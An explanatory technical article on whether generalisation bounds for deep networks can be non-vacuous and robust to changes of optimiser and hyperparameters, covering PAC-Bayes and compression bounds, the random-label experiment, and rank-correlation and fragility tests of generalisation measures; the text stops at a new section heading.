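# Can generalisation bounds for deep networks be non-vacuous and robust to changes in optimiser and hyperparameters?

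## What a generalisation bound states and when it is vacuous

Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on data it was not trained on. A generalisation bound is a mathematical upper limit on the model's error on such data, usually calculated from the training data and the model itself. Statisticians have proved such bounds since the early 1970s, and they work well for small models with plenty of data. Most fail for deep neural networks, the large layered models behind current image recognition and language systems. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports that most bounds for medium-to-large networks are still vacuous, which means that they guarantee nothing better than random guessing. Many bounds also change sharply when someone alters a detail of training that barely affects the real error. A bound can have either of these faults without the other.

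### Training vocabulary

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and applies a simple non-linear step, and the last layer's output gives the prediction. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer, each of which produces one output number. Networks often have far more weights than there are training examples. For example, researchers routinely train networks with over a million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes that has 50,000 training images.

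Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the loss over the batch)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales the step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute the gradient. An optimiser is any rule for turning gradients into steps. Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set that weight's step size. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly towards zero at each step. With plain SGD, this is equivalent to adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the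 sum of the squared weights.

A training setting is a specific combination of optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, width, depth, training-set size and dataset. Two settings can both reach zero training error and nearly the same test error but end at very different weights.

### Risk, gap and bound

The theory assumes that the training examples and all future examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but not one in dispute when people ask why deep networks generalise.

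The true risk of a trained classifier h, written R(h), is the probability that it misclassifies a new example drawn from the data distribution. Its empirical risk, R̂(h), is the fraction of the n training examples that it misclassifies. The generalisation gap is R(h) − R̂(h). A network that misclassifies none of its training images and 14% of new ones has a gap of 0.14. We cannot compute the true risk directly because we do not know the distribution.

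A generalisation bound therefore takes this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + penalty

The probability is over the random draw of the training set. With δ = 0.05, if we drew a thousand training sets and computed the bound on each, we would expect at most about fifty of the resulting limits to be false. Families of bounds differ mostly in the penalty and the quantities that go into it.

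### The test-set bound

The easiest bound uses data that training never touched. Hold back m labelled examples, train on the rest, then count the errors on the held-out part. For a model chosen without those examples, the m outcomes behave like independent tosses of a coin with bias R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits how far their average is likely to stray from R(h). With probability at least 1 − δ,

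R(h) ≤ (error on the held-out examples) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the margin is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 0.012. With 95% confidence, a network that misclassifies 5% of 10,000 test items has a true risk of at most 6.2%, whatever its width, depth or optimiser. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the bound with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the margin to 0.014.

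The same step fails on the training examples, for a reason that shapes every other bound. For any one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that misleading samples are rare, but, as Nagarajan points out, it does not identify them. Training picks the model after seeing the sample, so it could pick, for every possible sample, a model for which that sample is misleading. A lookup table of the training set does this, with zero empirical risk on any sample and chance performance elsewhere. The classical remedy, uniform convergence, is a guarantee that holds simultaneously, on the same sample, for all the models training might have returned. Covering so many models requires a larger penalty.

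Since a simple count on held-out data gives a margin of 0.012, bounds computed from training data need some other justification. Nagarajan lists three uses for a bound: to explain why networks generalise, to predict how well a given network will do, and to improve training. Held-out data work well for prediction, although labels cost money and most people would rather train on the labelled data. They are close to useless for explanation, because they show that a network does well on unseen data but not why. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls the test-set bound "essentially silent" as a theory, because the estimate is tied to every detail of the learned weights and the data. It therefore can't be used to predict what would happen at twice the width or with half the data. To improve training, an optimiser can reduce a penalty that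 depends on the weights, but a test-set margin depends only on m and δ. The practical case for training-data bounds is therefore weak wherever spare labelled data exist, but the scientific case is a good deal stronger.

### Counting bits

One of the simplest training-data bounds depends on how briefly somebody can write the trained model down. Before seeing the data, fix a code that assigns a string of bits to each model, with no string forming the beginning of another. Suppose model h takes C bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all models in the code at once,

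R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that, for a single fixed model, the probability that the gap exceeds t is at most exp(−2nt²). We then divide the permitted failure probability δ among the models, giving a model of C bits the share δ × 2^(−C). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the square root above. For any such code, the numbers 2^(−C) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ, and the probability that at least one model exceeds its limit is at most δ. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same inequality with a general prior probability P(h), so ln(1/P(h)) replaces C ln 2. It also adds a small term, 2 ln C, to account for encoding the string's length.

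With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network with one million weights at 16 bits each needs C = 16,000,000 bits, so C ln 2 is about 11.1 million. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives about 111, and the square root is about 10.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a penalty of 10.5 makes the bound vacuous even if the network makes no training errors. If the same network could be described in 5,000 bits, C ln 2 would be about 3,466 and the penalty about 0.19. With zero training errors on a ten-class problem, the bound falls below the 90% error of random guessing once the description is shorter than about 117,000 bits (just under 15 kilobytes), or about 0.12 bits per weight for a million-weight network.

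The penalty depends mostly on C. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) from 3 to 14, but the 5,000-bit penalty stays at 0.19. Using four times as much data only halves the penalty.

The bound also depends on the code, which must be chosen before seeing the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 19. Three observations show an unknown function sending 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits them and belongs to the class of 361 linear functions. The cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them, but predicts 9 at x = 0. It belongs to the class of cubics that begin x³ − 4x², which also has 361 members. A code built around either class would give a short description to the function in that class that fits the data. Choosing the second class after seeing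 the three points would be cheating, because the sample supplied the leading terms, but the inequality does not rank one class above the other beforehand.

The inequality therefore holds for every code, but it is useful only when the code happens to suit the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent appeals to the simplicity of individual trained models leave a gap, because no theorem connects that simplicity to good generalisation in the way that classical theorems do for simple classes of models. Bit counting does supply a theorem about a single trained model, but it gives a useful bound only if the model has a short description in a code chosen beforehand. The inequality does not explain why networks trained on real data should have such descriptions.

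### The PAC-Bayes inequality

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one model to a randomised one. Instead of a single network, take a probability distribution Q over networks, and draw a fresh network from Q for each prediction. The analyst fixes another distribution P, the prior, before seeing the training data; Q, the posterior, may depend on the data in any way. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues give, for an error between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

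R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

R(Q) is the true risk averaged over networks drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) is their average empirical risk. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over draws from Q. It is zero when the posterior Q equals the prior P, and grows as Q concentrates on networks to which P assigns little probability. The last term, ln(2√n/δ), accounts for the confidence level and is only 9.1 for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) describes the bound as starting from a guarantee for the prior, which is easy to obtain because the prior does not depend on the data, and extending it to other distributions with a penalty that grows with their distance from the prior.

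Suppose P and Q are normal distributions over the weights with standard deviation σ in every direction, with P centred on a starting point and Q on the trained weights. KL(Q‖P) is then the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². If training moved the weights a distance of 10, then σ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 5,000 and a penalty of about 0.22 at n = 50,000. With σ = 0.01, the divergence is 500,000 and the penalty is 2.2. More noise reduces the penalty, but the empirical risk stays low only if the network tolerates that noise.

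The bit-counting bound is the special case in which Q puts all its probability on one model and the prior gives each model in the code the probability 2^(−C). The average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) then has a single term, ln(1/2^(−C)), which equals C ln 2. The averaged risks become the ordinary risks of that model, and the result is the earlier inequality with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). In the 5,000-bit example, this change adds about 6 to a penalty of 3,466. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes the same reduction for a discrete prior and a deterministic predictor. A normal prior over real-valued weights instead gives any single setting of the weights probability zero, so the divergence for one exact network is infinite. To get a finite penalty, a researcher either rounds the weights so that the network has a finite description or adds noise so that Q has some spread.

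The square root is itself a simplification. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) starts from a sharper version,

kl(R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are, and derives the square-root form from it by Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². When the empirical risk is close to zero, as it usually is for deep networks, the simplification is expensive. With no training errors and a 5,000-bit model, the square root limits the true risk to about 19%, while solving the sharper version for R gives about 7%. The model and the data are the same in both calculations, so part of a bound's looseness can come from the choice of inequality.

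### When a bound is vacuous

Some papers call a limit "vacuous" only if it is trivially true; *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a limit above 100% error. A stricter and more useful standard counts any limit as vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing. With K equally common classes, that rate is 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The stricter standard matters for the sharper PAC-Bayes inequality, whose solution never goes above 1. For the million-weight network above, that inequality gives a limit immeasurably below 100%, which is no more informative than the 10.5 from the square root.

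Language models need a different threshold for vacuity. They predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in a vocabulary of size V. Their usual loss is the average of −log₂(probability given to the token that came next), in bits per token. A model that guesses uniformly gives every token probability 1/V and scores log₂ V bits, so a bound at or above log₂ V is vacuous.

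This loss has no maximum, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero, but the inequalities above need a loss with a limited range. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. The loss then stays within an interval of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and the square-root penalty is multiplied by Δ. A larger α narrows the interval but worsens the predictions, so they search for the α that best balances the two.

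GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, scored 4.35 bits per token on validation text after ordinary training. Lower is better, and uniform guessing scores 15.62, so the model did much better than guessing. Yet its bound was 70.76 bits per token, more than four times worse than guessing.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known demonstration that something was wrong with the classical bounds in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then replaced every training label with one of the ten classes at random and trained again with the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so one might expect training to stall.

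It did not. The table gives results for networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals). "Inception" and "AlexNet" are small versions of well-known image networks. The other two are plain networks, one with a single hidden layer and one with three, with 512 units in each layer.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
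|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomised, up to 90%, the error rate of guessing. Inception and the plain networks still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, but AlexNet failed to converge.

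A bound whose penalty depends only on the class of models (everything the architecture can represent) and the number of examples must also hold for pictures with random labels, because they are a legitimate data distribution. In the random-label run, the Inception network had an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of about 0.90, so the penalty must be at least about 0.90. The true-label run used the same architecture and number of examples, so the penalty is the same, and the bound cannot guarantee an error below about 90% for a network whose actual error was about 14%. Better constants would not help, because a smaller penalty would make the bound false for the random-label run.

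This argument shows why the standard measures of class size give vacuous bounds. Rademacher complexity is, in effect, a formal version of the experiment. It measures how well, on average, the best model in a class can match random ±1 labels on the training inputs, and it takes its maximum value of about 1 for a class that matches them perfectly. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) remark in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are already enough to make such bounds vacuous. Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm instead of the model class. It measures how much the result can change, in the worst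 case, when one training example changes. Because the worst case is taken over all labellings, uniform stability is the same for true labels and random ones.

A bound that depends on the particular trained model can be vacuous on random labels and still be small on true labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, and telling them apart takes about 166,000 bits. For nearly every random labelling, then, a network that fits it perfectly needs a description about that long in any code chosen beforehand. The penalty is therefore at least 1.07, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. On true labels, the bound can be small if the network has a shorter description.

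### Valid, non-vacuous, tight and tracking

Writers often praise or dismiss a bound without separating four different properties.

A bound is valid if its guarantee holds under its stated assumptions. Nagarajan shows how easily a bound can fail to be valid. The margin of a classifier on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. Suppose a bound's penalty were simply proportional to 1/margin. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 would multiply every margin by 100 and divide the penalty by 100, but it would change no predictions, so the true risk would stay the same. Repeating this would drive the penalty towards zero for any network that fits its training data, including one fitted to random labels, and the bound would falsely guarantee near-perfect generalisation. Valid margin bounds prevent this by dividing out the size of the weights.

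A valid bound can be vacuous, and a non-vacuous bound is not necessarily tight, meaning close to the true risk. Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds of 16% to 22% for randomised networks on a two-class version of MNIST. These are well below the 50% error of random guessing, but the error estimated from held-out data was about 3%. A bound can be non-vacuous even when it is close to 100%. Guessing the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 is wrong 99.99% of the time, so the 96.41% bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for a compressed GPT-2 counts as non-vacuous.

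A bound tracks if it rises and falls with the true risk as the training setting changes, which is a separate property from being non-vacuous. Suppose networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 have true risks of 6%, 5% and 4% on a ten-class problem. Bounds of 30%, 40% and 60% are all non-vacuous but rise as the true risk falls, while bounds of 600%, 500% and 400% are all vacuous but put the networks in the right order. A quantity that comes with no guarantee can also track, and many generalisation measures are of this kind.

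Dziugaite and colleagues report that the usual reply to a vacuous bound is that the constants in the proof are not the best possible and that the purpose was to identify what generalisation depends on. This reply is reasonable only if the bound tracks the generalisation gap, and many do not. VC-dimension bounds are vacuous for networks of realistic size and also wrongly predict the effect of changing width or depth. Some more recent bounds grow as the training set grows, while the real gap shrinks. Nagarajan considers an error about training-set size more serious than a failure to follow small variations caused by other settings, and would accept a numerically large bound that moved in parallel with the gap. How much weight each setting deserves is partly a matter of judgement and depends on what the bound is for.

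## What it means for a bound to be robust across training settings

Suppose two people train the same ten-class image classifier on the same 50,000 images, one with SGD and the other with Adam. Both networks fit the training data perfectly and have a true error rate of 5%, but the SGD network takes 5,000 bits to describe and the Adam network takes 200,000. The bit-counting bound therefore limits the error rate to 19% for the SGD network and 118% for the Adam network. Both limits are valid, but the second is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

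Whether this bound is robust depends on what "robust" means. It could mean that the bound stays valid whatever optimiser and hyperparameters produced the network, stays non-vacuous in every setting, or tracks the true risk from one setting to another. (Hyperparameters are choices made before training, such as the learning rate and the width.) These three meanings extend properties from the previous section. A fourth, new meaning is invariance, which means that the bound stays the same when a change in training leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

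The bit-counting bound in the example is valid in both settings but vacuous in one. If the two networks also make identical predictions, the bound is not invariant. We can't tell from the example whether the bound tracks the true risk, because the true risk is the same in both settings.

### Validity usually comes free

The bit-counting inequality covers all models in the code at once, and the PAC-Bayes inequality covers every posterior. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, write bounds of this kind in the general form

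P( for every h in H: |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ f(S, h) / n^a ) ≥ 1 − δ

where S is the training set, H is the class of models, f is a measure of complexity and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. The optimiser only picks one h from H. Because "for every h" stands inside the probability, the inequality already covers the model that SGD would pick, the one that Adam would pick, and one that somebody typed in by hand.

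If a bound holds for all networks simultaneously, someone can train 500 networks with different settings and report the one with the lowest bound, with no correction for the other 499. The test-set bound does require a correction. To choose the best of 500 networks on the same 10,000 held-out examples, one has to divide δ by 500, which raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.021. For the simultaneous bound, the analyst must still fix the code or prior before seeing the data, and trying k priors and reporting the best result adds ln k to the numerator of the PAC-Bayes penalty.

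Some bounds rely on properties of the training procedure instead, and these can lose their validity when the procedure changes. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, discuss a well-known one for SGD, which limits the generalisation gap averaged over training sets:

average gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps)

Here L limits how steeply the loss can change. The proof needs a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) loss and small enough steps, but the losses of deep networks are not convex. Even where the bound holds, doubling every learning rate doubles its value, however the true gap changes. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker avoid these assumptions by computing limits on the parameters training could have produced if some of the training examples had been swapped. These limits apply only to one algorithm with its hyperparameters, so they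 must be recomputed for a new learning rate.

A proof is enough to show that a bound holding for all models at once is valid, but we mostly need experiments to find out whether it is also non-vacuous, tracking and invariant.

### Seven desiderata and where they conflict

Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things a good theory of generalisation should provide. The table gives their 2020 verdicts on two existing families of bounds and on their own. "Weight-noise bounds" are those, mostly PAC-Bayes, that are smaller when the network tolerates changes to its weights. Their own "marginal-likelihood" bound depends on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data.

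| The predicted error should… | VC-dimension bound | Weight-noise bounds | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. be higher for harder data | no | yes | yes |
| 2. fall correctly as the training set grows | no | yes | yes |
| 3. reflect differences between architectures | no | mixed | yes |
| 4. reflect differences between optimisers | no | yes | no |
| 5. be close to the true error, or at least non-vacuous | no | mixed | yes |
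| 6. be cheap to compute | yes | mixed | promising |
| 7. come with a rigorous guarantee | yes | mixed | promising |

Valle-Pérez and Louis offer these informal marks for existing bounds only as an aid to the reader, but the marks show that the desiderata are hard to satisfy together. The measure that best followed changes in training hyperparameters was worst-case sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises under the most damaging small change to the weights. It did well on the fourth desideratum but badly on the seventh, because no theorem explained why it worked. The non-vacuous bounds of Dziugaite and Roy took a lot of computing and cover only a randomised network.

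The conflict is sharpest for the optimiser. The marginal-likelihood bound does not depend on the trained weights, so switching from SGD to Adam does not change it. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict which of the two will generalise better. The third item contains a similar tension, because a good prediction should change with the kind of architecture but hardly change with the number of weights once a network is large enough.

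Valle-Pérez and Louis conclude that the right trade-off depends on the application. Someone searching for a better architecture cares most about the third item, and someone deciding whether to collect more data cares most about the second. This seems right to me in practice, but it means that a bound is robust only relative to a stated set of changes.

### Averaged rank correlation

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of tracking in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied batch size, dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Using three values for each of these seven hyperparameters gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They trained every network until its training loss reached about 0.01, because differences in the remaining loss could otherwise have predicted the generalisation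 gap.

Their basic score is Kendall's rank correlation. Take two networks with generalisation gaps g and g′ and values μ and μ′ of some measure. Then

τ = average over all pairs of sgn(μ − μ′) × sgn(g − g′)

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A measure that ranks all the networks correctly scores 1, and one that reverses the ranking scores −1.

A measure can score well on τ by tracking a single influential hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth but orders networks of equal depth at random, which scores τ = 0.362. They therefore compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. They average τ over all groups for each hyperparameter to get a score ψ, then average the seven ψ scores to get Ψ. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on Ψ. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*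 (2020), which describes a contest in predicting generalisation, also uses the one-hyperparameter-at-a-time correlation as a metric.

Even a high Ψ does not show that the measure is related to the cause of generalisation. A higher learning rate might lower both the measure and the gap through separate mechanisms. Jiang and colleagues try to detect this by testing whether the measure still carries information about the gap once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that three or more hyperparameters could jointly produce a misleading association that this test would miss. Conditioning on all seven would not help, because nothing would be left to vary and every measure would score zero.

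### Sign-error and robust sign-error

Dziugaite and colleagues have a more basic objection to Ψ, which is that averaging hides failures. They define an environment as a pair of training settings that differ in one choice, such as depth 2 and depth 3 with everything else equal. They train ten networks with different random seeds in each setting, which gives 100 pairs per environment. For a measure C and generalisation gap G, the sign-error in environment e is

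SE(e, C) = ½ × average of [ 1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C) ]

where the primes mark the second network of each pair. The sign-error is 0 if the measure always predicts the direction of change, 1 if it always predicts the wrong direction, and 0.5 for a coin toss. A measure that does not change at all also scores 0.5. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all the environments in the family.

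Suppose measure A is always right in nine of ten environments and always wrong in the tenth, while measure B is wrong 30% of the time in all ten.

| | Environments 1–9 | Environment 10 | Average sign-error | Robust sign-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Measure B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average favours A. On the scale that Jiang and colleagues use, an average sign-error of 0.1 corresponds to 0.8 out of 1, which is a high score. But if the tenth environment is an increase in depth on a small dataset, anyone who uses A to decide whether to make that change will be wrong every time. Dziugaite and colleagues consider a theory flawed if it fails completely anywhere in its intended range, even if it succeeds elsewhere.

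Judging measures by their worst case is a harsh standard, and it can fail to distinguish between them. Dziugaite and colleagues found that all 24 measures they tested had a robust sign-error of 1, and they also reported averages and 90th percentiles. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the same kind of test to medical images, and many measures again scored 1.

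The result also depends on how finely one divides the environments. When Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all the pairs that shared a change, such as depth 2 to depth 3 at any width or learning rate, the worst scores of some measures fell well below 1. They varied the learning rate, width, depth, dataset and training-set size but trained every network with SGD, so their results cannot show whether a measure is robust to a change of optimiser.

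Small differences in test error are partly noise, so the study filters them out. With 10,000 test images, its rule discards any pair of networks whose measured errors differ by less than about two percentage points. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width remained after filtering. The sign-error therefore tests whether a measure tracks clear changes in generalisation, but not how it behaves when generalisation barely changes.

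The score also ignores how much a bound changes. A bound that goes from 30% to 31% gets the same score as one that goes from 30% to 3,000,000%. Dziugaite and colleagues chose this deliberately, since most of the bounds were vacuous and their numerical values meant little. In a separate test, they fitted one straight line from each measure to the generalisation gap, choosing the line to minimise the worst mean squared error over all environments. That test does take size into account, and a measure that passed it could predict the gap itself.

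### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, look at the cases that the sign-error filter removes. They call a measure fragile if a small training change that barely affects test error greatly changes its value or trend, and they also count it as a fragility if a measure fails to respond to harder data. They propose that anyone who introduces a measure should report at least three checks:

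- Vary the learning rate and the optimiser, and report whether the measure shifts by orders of magnitude while test error stays the same.
- Change the data, and see whether the measure ranks datasets by difficulty or follows the amount of label noise.
- Keep training after the training error has reached zero, and see whether the measure continues to drift.

An exact test of invariance is also possible for scale-invariant networks, whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Many modern networks are effectively scale-invariant because they have normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that training with a constant learning rate and weight decay can produce exactly the same predictions, at every step, as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable weight-decay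 schedule. After t steps, the weights in the second run are α^(−t) times as large, for some α below 1. With α = 0.9999, they are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. A measure that differs between the two runs therefore depends on something that does not affect predictions.

For ordinary training runs, they compute a score called the conditional measure spread (CMS). Take all pairs of runs, on the same dataset and architecture, whose test errors differ by at most d. Then

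CMS = median over these pairs of |ln C − ln C′|

A CMS of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with nearly equal test error. Part of that spread comes from random seeds. The excess spread (eCMS) is the median for pairs with different hyperparameters minus the median for pairs that differ only in their seed, or zero if the result is negative.

Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images. They used seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers (Adam and SGD with momentum) and two stopping rules, with eight seeds for each combination. The table gives medians over the six pairings of dataset and architecture, with d set to one percentage point.

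| Measure | CMS | eCMS | Typical factor between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise scaled to each weight | 0.084 | 0.088 | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 0.194 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise on all weights | 0.516 | 0.638 | 1.7 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | 1.405 | 1.612 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms, rescaled for depth | 0.857 | 1.064 | 2.4 |
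| Product of spectral norms | 65.467 | 73.835 | about 10²⁸ |

Both PAC-Bayes rows use a prior centred on zero weights. The spectral norm of a layer is the most the layer can stretch an input. The eCMS can exceed the CMS because the CMS also includes pairs that differ only in their seed, and these lower the median.

The last two rows show a weakness in the score. Multiplying a measure by a constant leaves its CMS unchanged, but raising it to a power k multiplies the CMS by k. In a fifty-layer network, if every layer's norm changes by a factor of 3.7, the product changes by a factor of 10²⁸. The rescaled version takes a root of the product, with a degree that depends on the number of layers. For a fixed architecture and training-set size, it ranks networks in the same order as the product, yet its CMS is about 76 times smaller. The large value in the last row therefore comes partly from how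 the measure is written. This effect would disappear if the spread were compared with how much the same measure varies when test error does change.

### A norm that predicts risk without causing it

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, to show why a measure can predict well in one family of settings and fail in another. An SVM has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x for an input x. With labels y of +1 or −1, training finds the shortest w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example. The distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of w. A norm of 2 gives a gap of 0.5 on each side of the boundary, and a norm of 10 gives 0.1.

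If there are many more examples than input dimensions, a VC bound is enough to explain why the SVM generalises. But if we keep adding dimensions and the SVM generalises just as well, the VC bound cannot explain why, because it grows with the number of dimensions. A bound that grows with ‖w‖ and has no explicit dependence on dimension can explain this.

Yet the norm has no effect on the risk, because rescaling w after training changes the formula's value but not the predictions, as it did with the margins in the previous section. The norm is informative only because the SVM rule makes it depend on the data. When the two classes are far apart, the SVM finds a short w and also makes few errors.

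A norm can therefore track the risk across datasets while people use the SVM rule, but stop tracking it once they change the rule. Because demanding a causal measure could rule out measures that work over a useful range, Dziugaite and colleagues ask for reliable prediction over a stated range and do not claim to have identified causes. For deep networks, changing the optimiser could similarly break the relationship between a norm and the data.

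### Stability without information

The number of weights is the same for every optimiser, learning rate and seed, so its CMS and eCMS are zero, the best possible fragility scores. But it is a poor guide to generalisation. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, it scored 0 for the five hyperparameters that do not alter the architecture, −0.909 for depth and −0.171 for width, which gives a Ψ of −0.154. Larger networks usually had smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what the count predicts. Bounds based on the count are also usually vacuous.

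Zhang and Louis regard stability as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure, so their audit includes a check on data difficulty. The number of weights fails this check because it is the same whether a network is trained on random or true labels. A measure that varies little between networks with equal test error is useful only if it also changes when test error changes.

### Should a measure react to the optimiser?

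One objection is that fragility is sometimes desirable, because different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes lead to different solutions, some of which generalise better. On this view, a measure that ignores the optimiser discards information useful for choosing how to train a network.

Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the optimiser changes the learned function in a way that matters. They object to measures that change substantially while the test error and predictions stay essentially fixed. To separate the two cases, they propose comparing optimisers at matched points, such as the first time each network reaches 100% training accuracy, or using the exact rescaling of the weights.

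The reply is convincing for the rescaling test, where the two runs compute the same function and so must generalise equally well. It is weaker for the matched comparisons, because two networks that fit all the training data may still disagree on new data. The CMS matches runs on test error alone, and two networks with 10% error can disagree on as many as 20% of test images if they misclassify different images. A difference in the measure could then reflect a difference between the functions, even though their error rates are the same.

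A bound is only an upper limit, so it can differ between equally good networks and still be valid. The bounds of 118% for the Adam network and 19% for the SGD network both hold. However, the difference between them means that the bound cannot explain why both networks have 5% error, because whatever property raises the bound cannot be what determines the error in both.

### What a robust bound would be good for

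A bound that stayed non-vacuous and tracked the true risk across a wide family of settings would be good evidence that its penalty captures something generalisation depends on within that family. The bound could then be used to predict the risk at untried settings, which a test-set bound cannot do. The SVM example is a reason for caution about calling what the penalty captures a cause of generalisation.

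Such a bound could also help people choose between models without setting aside labelled data. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker suggest this use for theirs because they consider a guaranteed value more trustworthy than a numerical approximation. However, their main theorem bounds the gap averaged over possible training sets, while the person choosing has one particular network. Passing the sign-error test of Dziugaite and colleagues would not be enough for close decisions either, because the test excludes differences below about two percentage points and the leading candidates in a hyperparameter search are often closer than that.

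All of these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, largely concerns cases where they do not. It describes models that achieve low training loss and then act unsafely when the inputs shift or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. Infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ elsewhere, and the agenda attributes behaviour on new kinds of input more to the biases built into the training process than to the training loss.

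Even a perfectly tight and robust bound does not limit a model's error rate if the input distribution changes after deployment. Suppose one unusual kind of request makes up 0.1% of the training distribution, and a model gets all such requests wrong and everything else right. Its true risk on that distribution is 0.1%, and so is the tightest possible bound. If those requests make up half of the inputs after deployment, the model's error rate is 50%.

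## PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised networks and for the network as trained

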